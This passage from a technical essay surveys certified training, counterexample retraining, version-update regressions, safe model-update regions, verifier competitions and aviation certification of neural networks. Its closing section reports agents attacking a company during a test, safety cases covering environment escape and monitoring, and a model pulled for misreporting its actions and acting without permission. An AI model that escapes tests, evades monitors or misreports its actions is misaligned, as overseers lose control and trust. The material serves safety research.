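On the 9 networks that were already safe, the new advice matched the old in 96.25 percent of test situations on average. Lin and colleagues call this loss of accuracy mild, but the advice changed in about one situation in 27 even though the old networks already had the required properties. The comparison is less informative for the 36 unsafe networks, because some of their advice was wrong and a safe network should disagree with it. The collisions that Bak and Tran found in simulation also show that properties of single pieces of advice don't establish that the aircraft stay apart.

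A second task specified 500 properties for a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, and the original network satisfied 328. ART raised this to 481 after 100 passes through the data and then settled at weights it could no longer improve, while accuracy fell from 99.87 to 96.83 percent. A correctness loss of zero proves that the network satisfies all the properties, but ART does not guarantee that training will reach zero. The developer cannot tell from such a failure whether the 500 properties conflict, the network is too small or the search went wrong.

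### Two meanings of refinement

"Refinement" in ART's name comes from program analysis and doesn't mean what Morgan means by it. In program analysis, an abstraction treats many inputs together as one region. Refining the abstraction splits that region into smaller ones, such as four, which makes the analysis more precise. The split doesn't change the network or its answers.

A program refinement step must preserve earlier guarantees. ART has such a rule for its cuts, which divide a region into smaller ones, but not for its weight updates. Lin and colleagues define an order on sets of regions and prove that it is transitive and that separately refined parts can be combined, much like ⊑. If a network meets the requirement on all the smaller regions, it meets it on the original region. The order compares ways of dividing up one requirement, not networks. After a weight update, the new network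 can disagree with the old one on any input, and it may break the requirement in a region where the old one met it.

### Retraining on counterexamples

A developer can also keep the verifier outside training and run it on the trained network. If it finds an input that breaks the requirement, the developer adds this counterexample to the training data, trains again and reruns the verifier. The loop stops when the verifier proves the requirement, so any network it produces comes with a proof. Whether it stops depends on the inputs and on how well each retraining succeeds.

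A database can use a small network to predict where a record sits in a sorted table. If the prediction must be within 100 places of the true position for each of a million stored keys, the verifier can check every key. If each retraining gets all the collected counterexamples right, every round must add a key that is not yet in the collection, so the loop ends after at most a million rounds. But gradient training can make the prediction for one key worse while improving it for another, and the network may be too small to fit them all. The verifier may then return the same keys again and again.

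With a continuous range of inputs, the loop may never end, even if every retraining succeeds. Suppose a heating controller must supply at least 5 kilowatts whenever a room is more than 10 degrees too cold, and it supplies *w* × *d* kilowatts when the room is *d* degrees too cold. Any *w* of at least 0.5 meets the requirement. If the first counterexample is *d* = 20 and retraining raises *w* just enough to correct it, *w* becomes 0.25 and the controller fails only between 10 and 20 degrees. If the verifier always returns the middle of the failing range, the next counterexamples are 15, 12.5 and 11.25, and *w* becomes 0.333, 0.4 and 0.444. *w* keeps getting closer to 0.5 but never reaches it.

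Two changes would end this loop. If the verifier returned the worst violation, at the edge of the range, one retraining would almost be enough. If training aimed at 5.1 kilowatts instead of 5, the loop would stop after six counterexamples. Neither change guarantees that the loop will end for a large network, where correcting the output for one input can cause violations at others.

Lin and colleagues tried the loop on eight representative ACAS Xu networks, collecting counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal. They stopped after 20 rounds because the results had stopped improving, and most of the networks still violated their properties. Training on 5,000 points sampled from the regions did no better. Both approaches could also greatly reduce the networks' accuracy. Lin and colleagues developed the rival method, ART, and may have tuned the loop less carefully, but the outcome is plausible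 because a counterexample corrects the network at one point in a five-dimensional space, whereas ART's loss covers every point in a region.

### An obligation at every update

Certified training is closer to a proof obligation than anything else in ordinary network development. Its bound is an exact inequality about all inputs in a region, and software can compute it at every update. Computing the bound with intervals takes two multiplications by the weights in each layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, compared with one for running the network.

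But training accepts an update whether or not the inequality holds. In the radar example, the bound did not prove the property for any of the networks produced by the first ten updates, and ART continued training from each one. In stepwise refinement, the developer would have had to stop at the first failed proof obligation. A developer could impose this discipline on training by waiting until the bound first proves the property and then rejecting any update after which it no longer does. Every accepted network would then refine the one before it in Back's relative sense, with respect to that one property.

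Even then, the proofs wouldn't build on one another. The intervals are computed for particular weights, and an update that changes every weight changes nearly every interval, so the computer has to prove the property again from the beginning. Using intervals over the weights as well as the inputs can avoid this for small changes. In the square-root derivation, by contrast, choosing *m* := (*r* + *q*) div 2 left the proof of the loop unchanged.

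The updates also produce no intermediate specifications. Each early step of the square-root derivation left a new specification that later steps could rely on. In certified training, the requirement stays the same after every update, and the weights don't show which parts of it are settled. ART does keep its list of regions from round to round, but the list shows only where the analysis had to divide regions more finely, not why the network is correct there.

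## Keeping a property while the weights change

A proof from certified training, or from a verifier run on the finished network, covers one setting of the weights. Engineers later train most networks on new data, teach them another task or replace them with a new version. Each of these changes can undo properties anywhere in the network's behaviour.

### What new versions lose

A negative flip is an input that the old version of a model gets right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counted negative flips in five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both versions answered the same questions, always choosing the most probable next word so that the answers were repeatable.

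The table gives the percentage of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong. The brackets show the change in overall accuracy in percentage points. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions, GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder mathematics problems.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4 (+8.2) | 4.2 (+9.2) | 6.1 (+19.6) |
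| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3 (+2.1) | 2.6 (+3.1) | 5.2 (+7.5) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 (−0.6) | 8.1 (+4.8) | 20.0 (+23.6) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3 (+1.8) | 23.6 (+12.7) | 55.2 (+1.8) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 (+14.2) | 4.9 (+35.6) | 17.7 (+32.0) |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases, but after every update the model failed some problems it had previously solved. The new Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old one had solved, yet its overall score was higher. In a programming test, the old Qwen model correctly computed the number of collisions between two lines of *n* cars as *n* × *n*, while the new one answered *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

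Some of these losses are less serious than they look. The models had to answer MMLU-Pro questions without working anything out, and the old versions got only 28 to 42 percent right, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 also have layers of a different width from their predecessors, so they were almost certainly trained separately rather than continued from the old models. But users who switch to a new version still lose the old answers.

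Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in the new answer, that would let engineers send risky questions back to the old version. No sign worked across all tasks and updates. In three trials that sent back the riskiest 10 percent of questions, overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points.

Engineers can reduce negative flips by changing how they train a network. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that have to learn additional classes. They trained the new network to imitate the old one where the old one was right, and adjusted the loss to favour the old classes. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, the share of old-class test images that flipped fell from 14.0 to 9.3 percent, with almost no change in overall error. On ImageNet it fell from 9.2 to 6.1 percent. The method gives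 no guarantee for any particular image.

### Small changes with wide effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, starting from its existing weights. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chatbot, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 1,000 examples of sorting news articles by topic. They then gave it malicious instructions that it had not seen in training, and 2.4 percent of its replies were unsafe. The figure rose to 16.4 percent when 50 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, and to 46.8 percent when 200 were. Accuracy at sorting news stayed between 81 and 85 percent throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the increase in unsafe replies.

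Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Their own experiment gives little support for this, because harmless examples alone left the rate of unsafe replies at 2.4 percent.

Engineers often try to protect a model during fine-tuning by keeping its weights close to their starting values. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that this is not enough. For example, a model might have a million weights, one for each possible input feature, and output the sum of the weights for the features present. If fine-tuning has to raise the output by 1 on an example with every feature, gradient descent raises each weight by a millionth, so the weights move a distance of only 0.001. But the output rises by 0.5 for every input with half of the features.

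In general, suppose fine-tuning must change the outputs on its examples by *r*, and those outputs can change by at most *σ* per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must then move by at least *r*/*σ*. Suppose also that each unit of movement in the directions given by the examples' gradients changes the outputs on other inputs by a root mean square of at least *γ*. Those outputs must then change by at least *γr*/*σ*. In the example above, *σ* is 1,000 and *γ* is 500, which gives 0.5. A penalty on distance cannot reduce this figure, because even the shortest move that fits the examples changes the other outputs by that much.

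For models that are not linear in their weights, Awasthi and colleagues prove the same bound up to a constant factor. The proof assumes squared error, gradient descent, a few examples, and weights that move so little that the model behaves almost linearly. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, and the experiments used only linear and simple non-linear models. The theorem is therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation for the odd effects seen in language models, such as when a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer unrelated questions like a person from the 19th century.

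If *γ* is zero, the bound disappears, so the direction in which the weights move matters as well as the distance. Yang and colleagues penalise any movement at right angles to the difference between the weights of the original model and those of the version its developers had trained to be safe. Averaged over five proportions of harmful examples, from none to a fifth, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 21.5 to 4.1 percent. They call the region where a model stays safe a "narrow safety basin". But they mapped the basin by testing models at sampled points, and the penalty only discourages training from leaving it.

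### Properties built into the architecture

Guaranteeing a property throughout training requires a set of weight settings that all provably give the network that property, and a rule that no update may leave the set. If the initial weights are in the set and every update stays in it, then every later network has the property, by the same induction that Dijkstra used for loops. The proof about the set is needed only once, and after that each update requires only a check that the new weights are still in the set.

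The obligation disappears if the set contains every possible weight setting. Consider a model with one weight *w*:

*f*(*x*) = exp(*w*) × *x*

Since exp(*w*) is positive for every *w*, a larger *x* always gives a larger output. This proof holds for the starting weight, the trained weight and every weight in between, whatever the data and the learning rate.

A monotone network applies the same idea to many layers. Every layer multiplies its inputs by positive numbers and then applies a function that never decreases, such as ReLU. If a layer's inputs rise, its outputs cannot fall, and applying this layer by layer proves the same for the whole network. For this property, each layer has a contract that training cannot break. An engineer could use such a network to ensure that a car never brakes less hard because it is closing in faster on an obstacle.

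The restriction has drawbacks. A network with positive weights and ReLU can only produce curves that bend upwards or run straight, so it could not learn the square root, which rises but flattens out. Replacing some ReLUs with tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and levels off, removes this limit. The exponential form can also slow training, because the gradient for *w* contains the factor exp(*w*). Once *w* has fallen to −10, that factor is about 0.00005 and the weight hardly moves. Finally, monotonicity is a weak property, since the straight-line model from the first section is monotone and still gives 2 as the root of 3.

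An output-constraint layer can enforce stronger properties. It is a fixed calculation at the end of the network that turns any result into an acceptable one. The car in the crosswind stays on the road if its controller's output *c* satisfies |*c* + 2*y* − *y*₀| < 1.25, where *y* and *y*₀ are the last two sensor readings. If *u* is the output of an ordinary network, we can compute

*c* = *y*₀ − 2*y* + 1.2 × tanh(*u*)

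Then *c* + 2*y* − *y*₀ equals 1.2 × tanh(*u*), which is never more than 1.2 in size. The contract holds for every setting of the weights, including the random ones at the start of training, so nobody has to run Marabou again after retraining. (With 1.25 in place of 1.2, the contract could fail on a real computer, which rounds tanh of a large number to exactly 1.)

This works because a short formula gives the acceptable outputs for each input. An engineer could likewise add a layer to an ACAS Xu network that removes the option "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing. Nobody could write such a layer for "report every pedestrian", because no formula determines which photographs contain a pedestrian. The guarantee comes entirely from the layer, just as it came from the proof assistant that checked a language model's output. Training only chooses among the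 answers that the layer allows.

The form of the layer also affects learning. If the engineer cuts off *u* at the limits instead of using tanh, the gradient is zero whenever *u* is outside them, so training gets no signal to bring it back.

### Weights from a solver

Singh, Vasic and Khurshid, in *Designing Neural Networks Using Logical Specs*, do without training. They write a specification in Alloy, a language for describing relations between objects, and have a solver look for weights that satisfy it. The inputs are all 0 or 1, and each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The solver has to find weights *W* and added numbers *B* such that

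for every input *i*, network(*W*, *B*, *i*) = specification(*i*)

To keep the search manageable, the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the added numbers are small integers. The solver proposes a candidate, and a verifier looks for an input on which it is wrong. If the verifier finds one, the solver's next candidate must be right on that input and all the earlier ones. This loop must end because a network with *n* binary inputs has only 2ⁿ cases, whereas retraining on counterexamples by gradient descent could go on for ever. The loop ends with either a correct network or a proof that no network of that shape is correct. If none exists, Singh and colleagues try a larger shape, which gives them the smallest network that works.

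For example, a gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs *a* and *b* is 1 needs three units. In the following solution, *h* and *k* are the two units in the first layer.

| *a* | *b* | *h*: is *a* + *b* > 0? | *k*: is *a* + *b* − 1 > 0? | Output: is *h* − *k* > 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues then connect such gates into larger networks by following the structure of the specification. One of their networks checks whether a relation assigns exactly one partner to each object. For ten objects, it has 93 percent fewer connections with this gate than when built from "and", "or" and "not" alone. The contracts of the networks' parts combine, so the construction is close to stepwise refinement.

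It also avoids a weakness of training on such tasks. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary models learned properties of relations from examples and scored well on test sets, but did much worse on the full set of inputs up to a certain size.

Synthesis requires a complete specification over 0s and 1s, and a developer who has one could simply run it as a program. Singh and colleagues do not expect synthesis to replace training. They suggest using a synthesised network as the starting point for training a more sophisticated one that keeps some basic properties. But the solver's proof covers only one setting of the weights, so it would no longer apply after the first gradient update. To train further, the developer would have to know how far the weights can move without losing those properties.

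### Regions in which every network passes

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such a region around a trained network. They call it a locally invariant domain. Let *φ*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the network with weights *θ* gives the wrong answer for input *x*, whose right answer is *y*, and 0 otherwise. A connected region *T* that contains the current weights is a locally invariant domain for the error rate *δ* if

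for every *θ*′ in *T*, E[*φ*(*θ*′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ *δ*

where E is the average over the inputs of the task. Every network in the region then has an error rate of at most *δ*. A region that contains only the current weights qualifies if the network is good enough, but it allows no learning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a large one.

Their region is a box, with an interval for each weight. To bound the outputs of all the networks in the box, they use interval arithmetic, as certified training does for a box of inputs. Here the weights vary too, so the radii follow a longer rule. If the weights have centres *W* and radii *R*, and the values entering the layer have centres *c* and radii *r*, then

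new radius = |*W*| × *r* + *R* × |*c*| + *R* × *r*

The classifier with the margin *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ has weights 1 and 2, so its margin is 1.4 on the example (1, 0.2) and 0.3 on the example (0.5, −0.1). If each weight varies by up to 0.4 while the inputs stay fixed, the margin can change by at most 0.4 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.48 on the first example and 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.24 on the second. The lowest possible margins are therefore 0.92 and 0.06. Both are positive, so every classifier with *w*₁ between 0.6 and 1.4 and *w*₂ between 1.6 and 2.4 gets both examples right.

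Suppose that training on a new task proposes the weights 0.2 and 2.3. The margin on the second example would be −0.13, so the answer would be wrong. The method therefore moves each weight to the nearest point of its interval, which gives 0.6 and 2.3. The margin is then 0.07, and the answer stays right. This projection takes almost no compute, and it works for updates from any source, including someone trying to remove the property. It does not guarantee that the model learns the new task.

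The search for the box alternates between widening the intervals and tightening them when the bound on the error rate gets too high. Each bound takes at most four times as much computation as running the network. The largest box is not always the most useful, because the search can enlarge a box by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the best boxes for the next task appeared early in the search, so they save several boxes along the way and choose among them later.

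After the second task, the network needs a second box, and later updates must stay inside both. Suppose the second box allows *w*₁ from 0.3 to 0.9 and *w*₂ from 2.1 to 2.9. The two boxes overlap where *w*₁ is between 0.6 and 0.9 and *w*₂ is between 2.1 and 2.4. The interval for each weight has shrunk from a width of 0.8 after the first task to 0.3. The overlap always contains the current weights, but it may shrink until no useful update fits inside.

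### How much the certificate covers

The definition refers to an average over all the inputs of a task, but the computer can only average over a sample. If the sample has *N* examples, then with probability at least 1 − *β* its accuracy exceeds the true one by no more than

√(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*))

With 1,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, this margin is √(4.605/2000) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. A box with 95 percent worst-case accuracy on the sample therefore guarantees only 90.2 percent on the task. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.5 points.

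The formula assumes that the developer fixed the box before drawing the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the sample as held-out data, but their published algorithm trains the network on a dataset and then uses the same dataset to search for the box. Because both the network and the box were fitted to these examples, the true accuracy may be lower than the margin allows.

A developer could fix this by certifying the finished box on examples not used to make it. One such sample would cover every later update. For each example, the interval calculation produces one result for whether all the networks in the box get it right, and the formula applies to the average of these results. If the developer certifies ten saved boxes on the same 1,000 examples, the margin rises to 5.9 points, because any of the ten could have passed by luck.

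The first experiment used Split-MNIST, a standard test in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each. When the three-layer network was given the pair each digit came from, every method designed to prevent forgetting did well. When it had to choose among all the digits seen so far, every method lost accuracy with each new task, and the box method did about as well as the heuristic methods while also guaranteeing a minimum accuracy.

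In a run with two tasks, the search for the box took 13 seconds on average, out of 43 seconds in total. An earlier method, InterContiNet, which starts with a large box and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy is high enough, took 70 seconds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet's intervals tend to collapse and that its published learning rates range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. They are describing a competitor to their own method, but such a wide range does suggest that InterContiNet is hard to tune.

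The guarantee for old tasks can keep a network from learning new ones well. In a test with two tasks, a network confined to an ordinary box reached 20 percent accuracy on the second. When the search could use some data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs. So the method works much better if the developer already knows what the next update is for.

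In the second experiment, a ResNet18 learned pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in sequence. The whole network was trained on the first pair, but later training updated only the final part, which turns the network's internal features into a label. In the experiments on detecting hate speech, companies' large language models turned each text into a list of numbers, and only a single layer on top of those numbers was trained and certified. The language models never changed, so the results do not show that a box can preserve a chatbot's safety during fine-tuning.

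The methods stop at the last layers because interval arithmetic overestimates the effect of changes in earlier ones. Suppose a first-layer unit has the value 1, the next layer computes 5 times and 4 times that value, and the output is the difference, which is 1. If the first unit can vary by 0.1 either way, so can the output. Interval arithmetic treats the two intermediate values as independent, with ranges 4.5 to 5.5 and 3.6 to 4.4, so it lets the output vary by 0.9. If a number added in the last layer can vary by 0.1, interval arithmetic lets the output vary by only 0.1. The search therefore gives late weights wide intervals and early weights very narrow ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen.

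The certificate also limits the error rate but doesn't protect particular answers. If the old network is right on 95 percent of inputs and the box guarantees 90 percent, an update may turn up to 10 percent of all inputs into negative flips. The calculation can protect individual examples in the sample. In the two-weight classifier, both examples stay correct after every update within the box, because the lowest margin on each is positive. A developer could keep a list of cases that must never fail and require a positive margin on all of them. This pointwise requirement would survive training, but only for the listed inputs.

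### Changing the proof together with the model

A box keeps one requirement fixed while the weights change. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) consider what happens when the assumptions behind a proof turn out to be wrong. Each of their models describes a machine, such as a car, and consists of equations for how it moves, a control program, a safety property, and a formal proof that the program maintains the property. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

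A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its proof and returns a new model and a new proof. Fulton and Platzer point out that a model's equations are usually assumptions about the world, while the control program follows from the equations and the safety property. When data contradict the equations, many of their updates change the equations to fit the data, then derive a new control program and adapt the proof.

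In the crosswind example, the contract's limit of 1.25 assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step. If the wind can change by up to *g* units per step, the same proof gives a limit of 2.25 − *g*. Suppose measurements show that the wind can change by 1.1. The contract then becomes |*c* + 2*y* − *y*₀| < 1.15, and an engineer would have to reduce the factor 1.2 in the output layer to, say, 1.1. If the wind could change by 2.25 or more, the limit would be zero or negative and no controller could meet the contract. The developer would find this out from the arithmetic before building one.

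Of the methods that keep a property through later changes, this is the closest to a refinement chain. Each update produces the model and proof that the next one needs, so a developer can apply many in sequence. Each new proof reuses the old one, and each update changes one thing that a person can name, such as the wind limit. An update that only widens what the environment may do is a refinement in the classical sense, because it weakens the precondition and keeps the postcondition. For example, the controller for the stronger wind also meets the old contract. Other updates replace one description of the world with another and preserve only the safety property.

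The method applies to equations and control programs, and nothing is proved about the weights of a learned policy. While the machine runs, one monitor checks whether the proved control program allows each action, and another checks whether the machine moves as the equations predict. The policy may choose any allowed action, so training can change it freely, as with an output-constraint layer.

Fulton and Platzer also allow for uncertainty about which model is right. The machine starts with several models, each with its own proof, and takes only actions that are safe according to all of them. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared if the road is wet or at 6 if it is dry. It needs 12.5 metres to stop on a wet road and 8.3 on a dry one, so it must begin to brake with at least 12.5 metres left. If a short touch on the brakes slows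 the car at 6 metres per second squared, the wet-road model cannot be right, and the car may now wait until 8.3 metres. Fulton and Platzer also give a version of the algorithm that favours actions likely to rule out a model. The guarantee holds only if one of the models is accurate.

Here, too, the permitted choices are an intersection, but the intersection grows whenever the machine rules out a model. The boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can only shrink, because the old tasks continue to apply. Each step of stepwise refinement also restricts later steps, but the developer chooses what to give up and leaves the rest of the program open. Loose interval bounds shrink a box whether or not the property depends on the weights affected.

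Developers who keep old data can recover some of the lost room for changing the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did this by storing examples from the earlier tasks and computing a new box around the current weights whenever learning stalled. With 15,000 stored examples, their method beat A-GEM, a standard method that also reuses old data, on the hardest version of the digit test. But each new box needs a new certificate for all the earlier tasks, so the developer has to keep data from those tasks for as long as the network keeps learning.

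## Judging a claim that a trained network is correct by construction

Researchers have begun to call trained networks "correct by construction", as in the title of Flinkow's slides on differentiable logic. But training with a logical loss does not by itself prove a network correct. A trained network has no refinement chain, so a claim that it is correct must rest on other evidence, such as verification of the finished weights, documentation of the process that produced them, or an argument that the surrounding system limits the harm the network can do.

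### What verifiers can prove about finished networks

Since 2020 researchers have compared network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each test gives a tool a network, a property with a precondition and a postcondition, and a time limit. The tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample or give up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools entered the latest round, whose main track had 3,373 tests. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of them, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

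The ACAS Xu networks are no longer hard for these tools. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per property and sometimes never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tests with a limit of 116 seconds per test, though other tests were harder. The properties held in 139 of the ACAS Xu tests and failed in 47.

| Task of the network | Weights | Inputs | Tests settled by the best tool |
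|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generating pictures of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the number of weights. The picture generators are the largest networks in the table, but a tool can cut their five-input regions into small pieces, which is infeasible with 3,072 inputs. The scores also depend on how people chose the tests. For CIFAR-100 they left out photographs that a simple method could already verify, so 80 percent understates what the tools can do on photographs in general. Another set of 60 tests, on networks made by certified training, deliberately included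 some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The best tool settled 38 of the 60.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. It had 18 tests, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. The competition also included two small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each. Their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The language models that Sheng and Lu compared are about 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

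One set of tests does concern text. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights uses 30 numbers to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The test designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The tool has to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. This property is useful for a filter in front of a chatbot, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT.

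### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample. One new tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, another did so 94 times, and the winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tests. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Competition organisers can expose a wrong counterexample by running the network on it. Wrong proofs are much harder to expose, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and penalise a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some test designers therefore plant counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues also want tools to output proofs that separate software can check, as a proof assistant did for seL4.

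The proof must also hold for the arithmetic the deployed network uses. Suppose a unit adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000. The exact result is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which networks commonly use, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the result is 0. If the unit adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that the output is always 1 even though the deployed network could output 0.

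Real discrepancies are usually far smaller, but they matter when an output is close to a limit. In 2026 the competition accepted a counterexample as a refutation only if a fixed version of the software reproduced the violation exactly. A counterexample whose outputs missed a violation by at most 0.0001 still earned its tool full points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers about a borderline case without a penalty for either.

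Verifiers also usually work on a copy of the network translated into a standard file format, ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation described convolution, the main operation in image classifiers, in one sentence with no mathematical definition. CompCert's theorem connects the source program to the compiled code, but no comparable theorem connects the verified copy of a network to the one that runs.

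### Traceability in aviation

Verification covers the properties that someone has written down. For everything else, regulators look at how the developer built the system. Rueß and Burton write that traditional safety engineering assumes a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that engineers can test, a well-defined operating environment, and a complete and correct specification before operation begins. A car's automatic emergency brake already violates the first assumption, since it has to act faster than a driver can react.

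Under DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aircraft software, developers write system requirements, refine them into detailed low-level requirements, and write code to meet those. One objective is that all source code be traceable to low-level requirements. In the square-root program, a reviewer can trace the line *m* := (*r* + *q*) div 2 to the requirement *r* < *m* < *q*, and from there to the specification. Code that traces to no requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something nobody asked for. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements, design and code on the way down and a matching test or review for each on the way up.

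DO-178C does not require a proof of correctness, so software developed under it differs less from machine learning than line 14 does from a chatbot. But its traceability objective has no counterpart for weights. The straight-line model's weight of 0.245 comes from all three examples at once, and no requirement specifies that number. An engineer can still trace the code that runs a network to a description of the network, but that description lists the weights as given constants, so they can't be traced any further.

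The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance on machine learning applications that assist people or work with them. In place of refinement steps, its learning assurance process calls for traceable records of the data and training. If an aircraft must recognise runways in rain at dusk, the records link that requirement to a requirement on the dataset, then to the pictures that satisfy it, the training settings, and the results on separate test pictures.

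The process is W-shaped because a network goes through development twice. The first descent runs from the requirements through data collection to training, and the first ascent tests the trained model. On the second descent, engineers convert the model for the aircraft's own computer, which may have less memory and coarser arithmetic. On the second ascent, they test the converted model, check again that the data and training were adequate, and return to the original requirements. The middle of the W therefore addresses differences between the trained network and the deployed one, which a verifier can miss.

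Following the W shows that developers looked for errors in an orderly way, but it cannot show that the network is right on a particular runway picture nobody tested. Regulators have also had to work out how an applicant could meet the objectives. EASA commissioned a two-year project from Airbus Protect and two partners to find concrete ways to meet them.

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee first published a statement of concerns, which concluded that existing aviation standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems (Warwick, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*). Its standard will be called both ED-324 and ARP6983, and EUROCAE (2025) opened a draft for public comment in August 2025. Slides from the same month by SAE International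 and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's page for the committee had given the end of 2026. In its annual report of June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

### Proofs that a computation took place

There are ways to check whether records of training are true. A developer can log the starting weights, the order of the batches and regular checkpoints, so that an auditor can rerun a few stretches of training and compare the results. Alternatively, the developer can publish cryptographic fingerprints of the data and the final weights, along with a proof that an agreed training program produced those weights from that data. If the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone can check it without seeing the data.

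Both methods verify which computation produced the weights, so they can help a reviewer establish that the network was trained with the data and settings in its documentation. But even if they certified every update to the straight-line model, it would still get some square roots wrong.

### A gate before a training run continues

Nobody has proved useful properties of the largest language models, and there is no agreed standard for certifying them. Developers have started to borrow safety cases from other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

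In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI extended the idea from the use of a system to its training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge as models grow and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

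According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜, the document must argue that training does not encourage bad behaviour, that the model cannot get out of its test environment, and that monitors would catch known kinds of misbehaviour. A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. The reviewers include the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that argument.

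Like a proof obligation, this gate can stop development. But a proof obligation is an exact statement, whereas the safety case is an argument that continuing is acceptably safe, given the safeguards. Senior staff judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and two careful reviewers may disagree without either making a logical mistake.

A programmer proves an obligation about a step that is already written down, whereas a safety case for continuing a training run concerns checkpoints that don't exist yet and relies on evidence from earlier checkpoints or other models. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Starting with smaller runs is sensible, but applying their results to the larger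 run assumes that they hold at that scale.

Evidence about one version's behaviour does not automatically apply to the next. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission. The company found the problem by testing the model before release, whereas a refinement step would have preserved the older model's behaviour.

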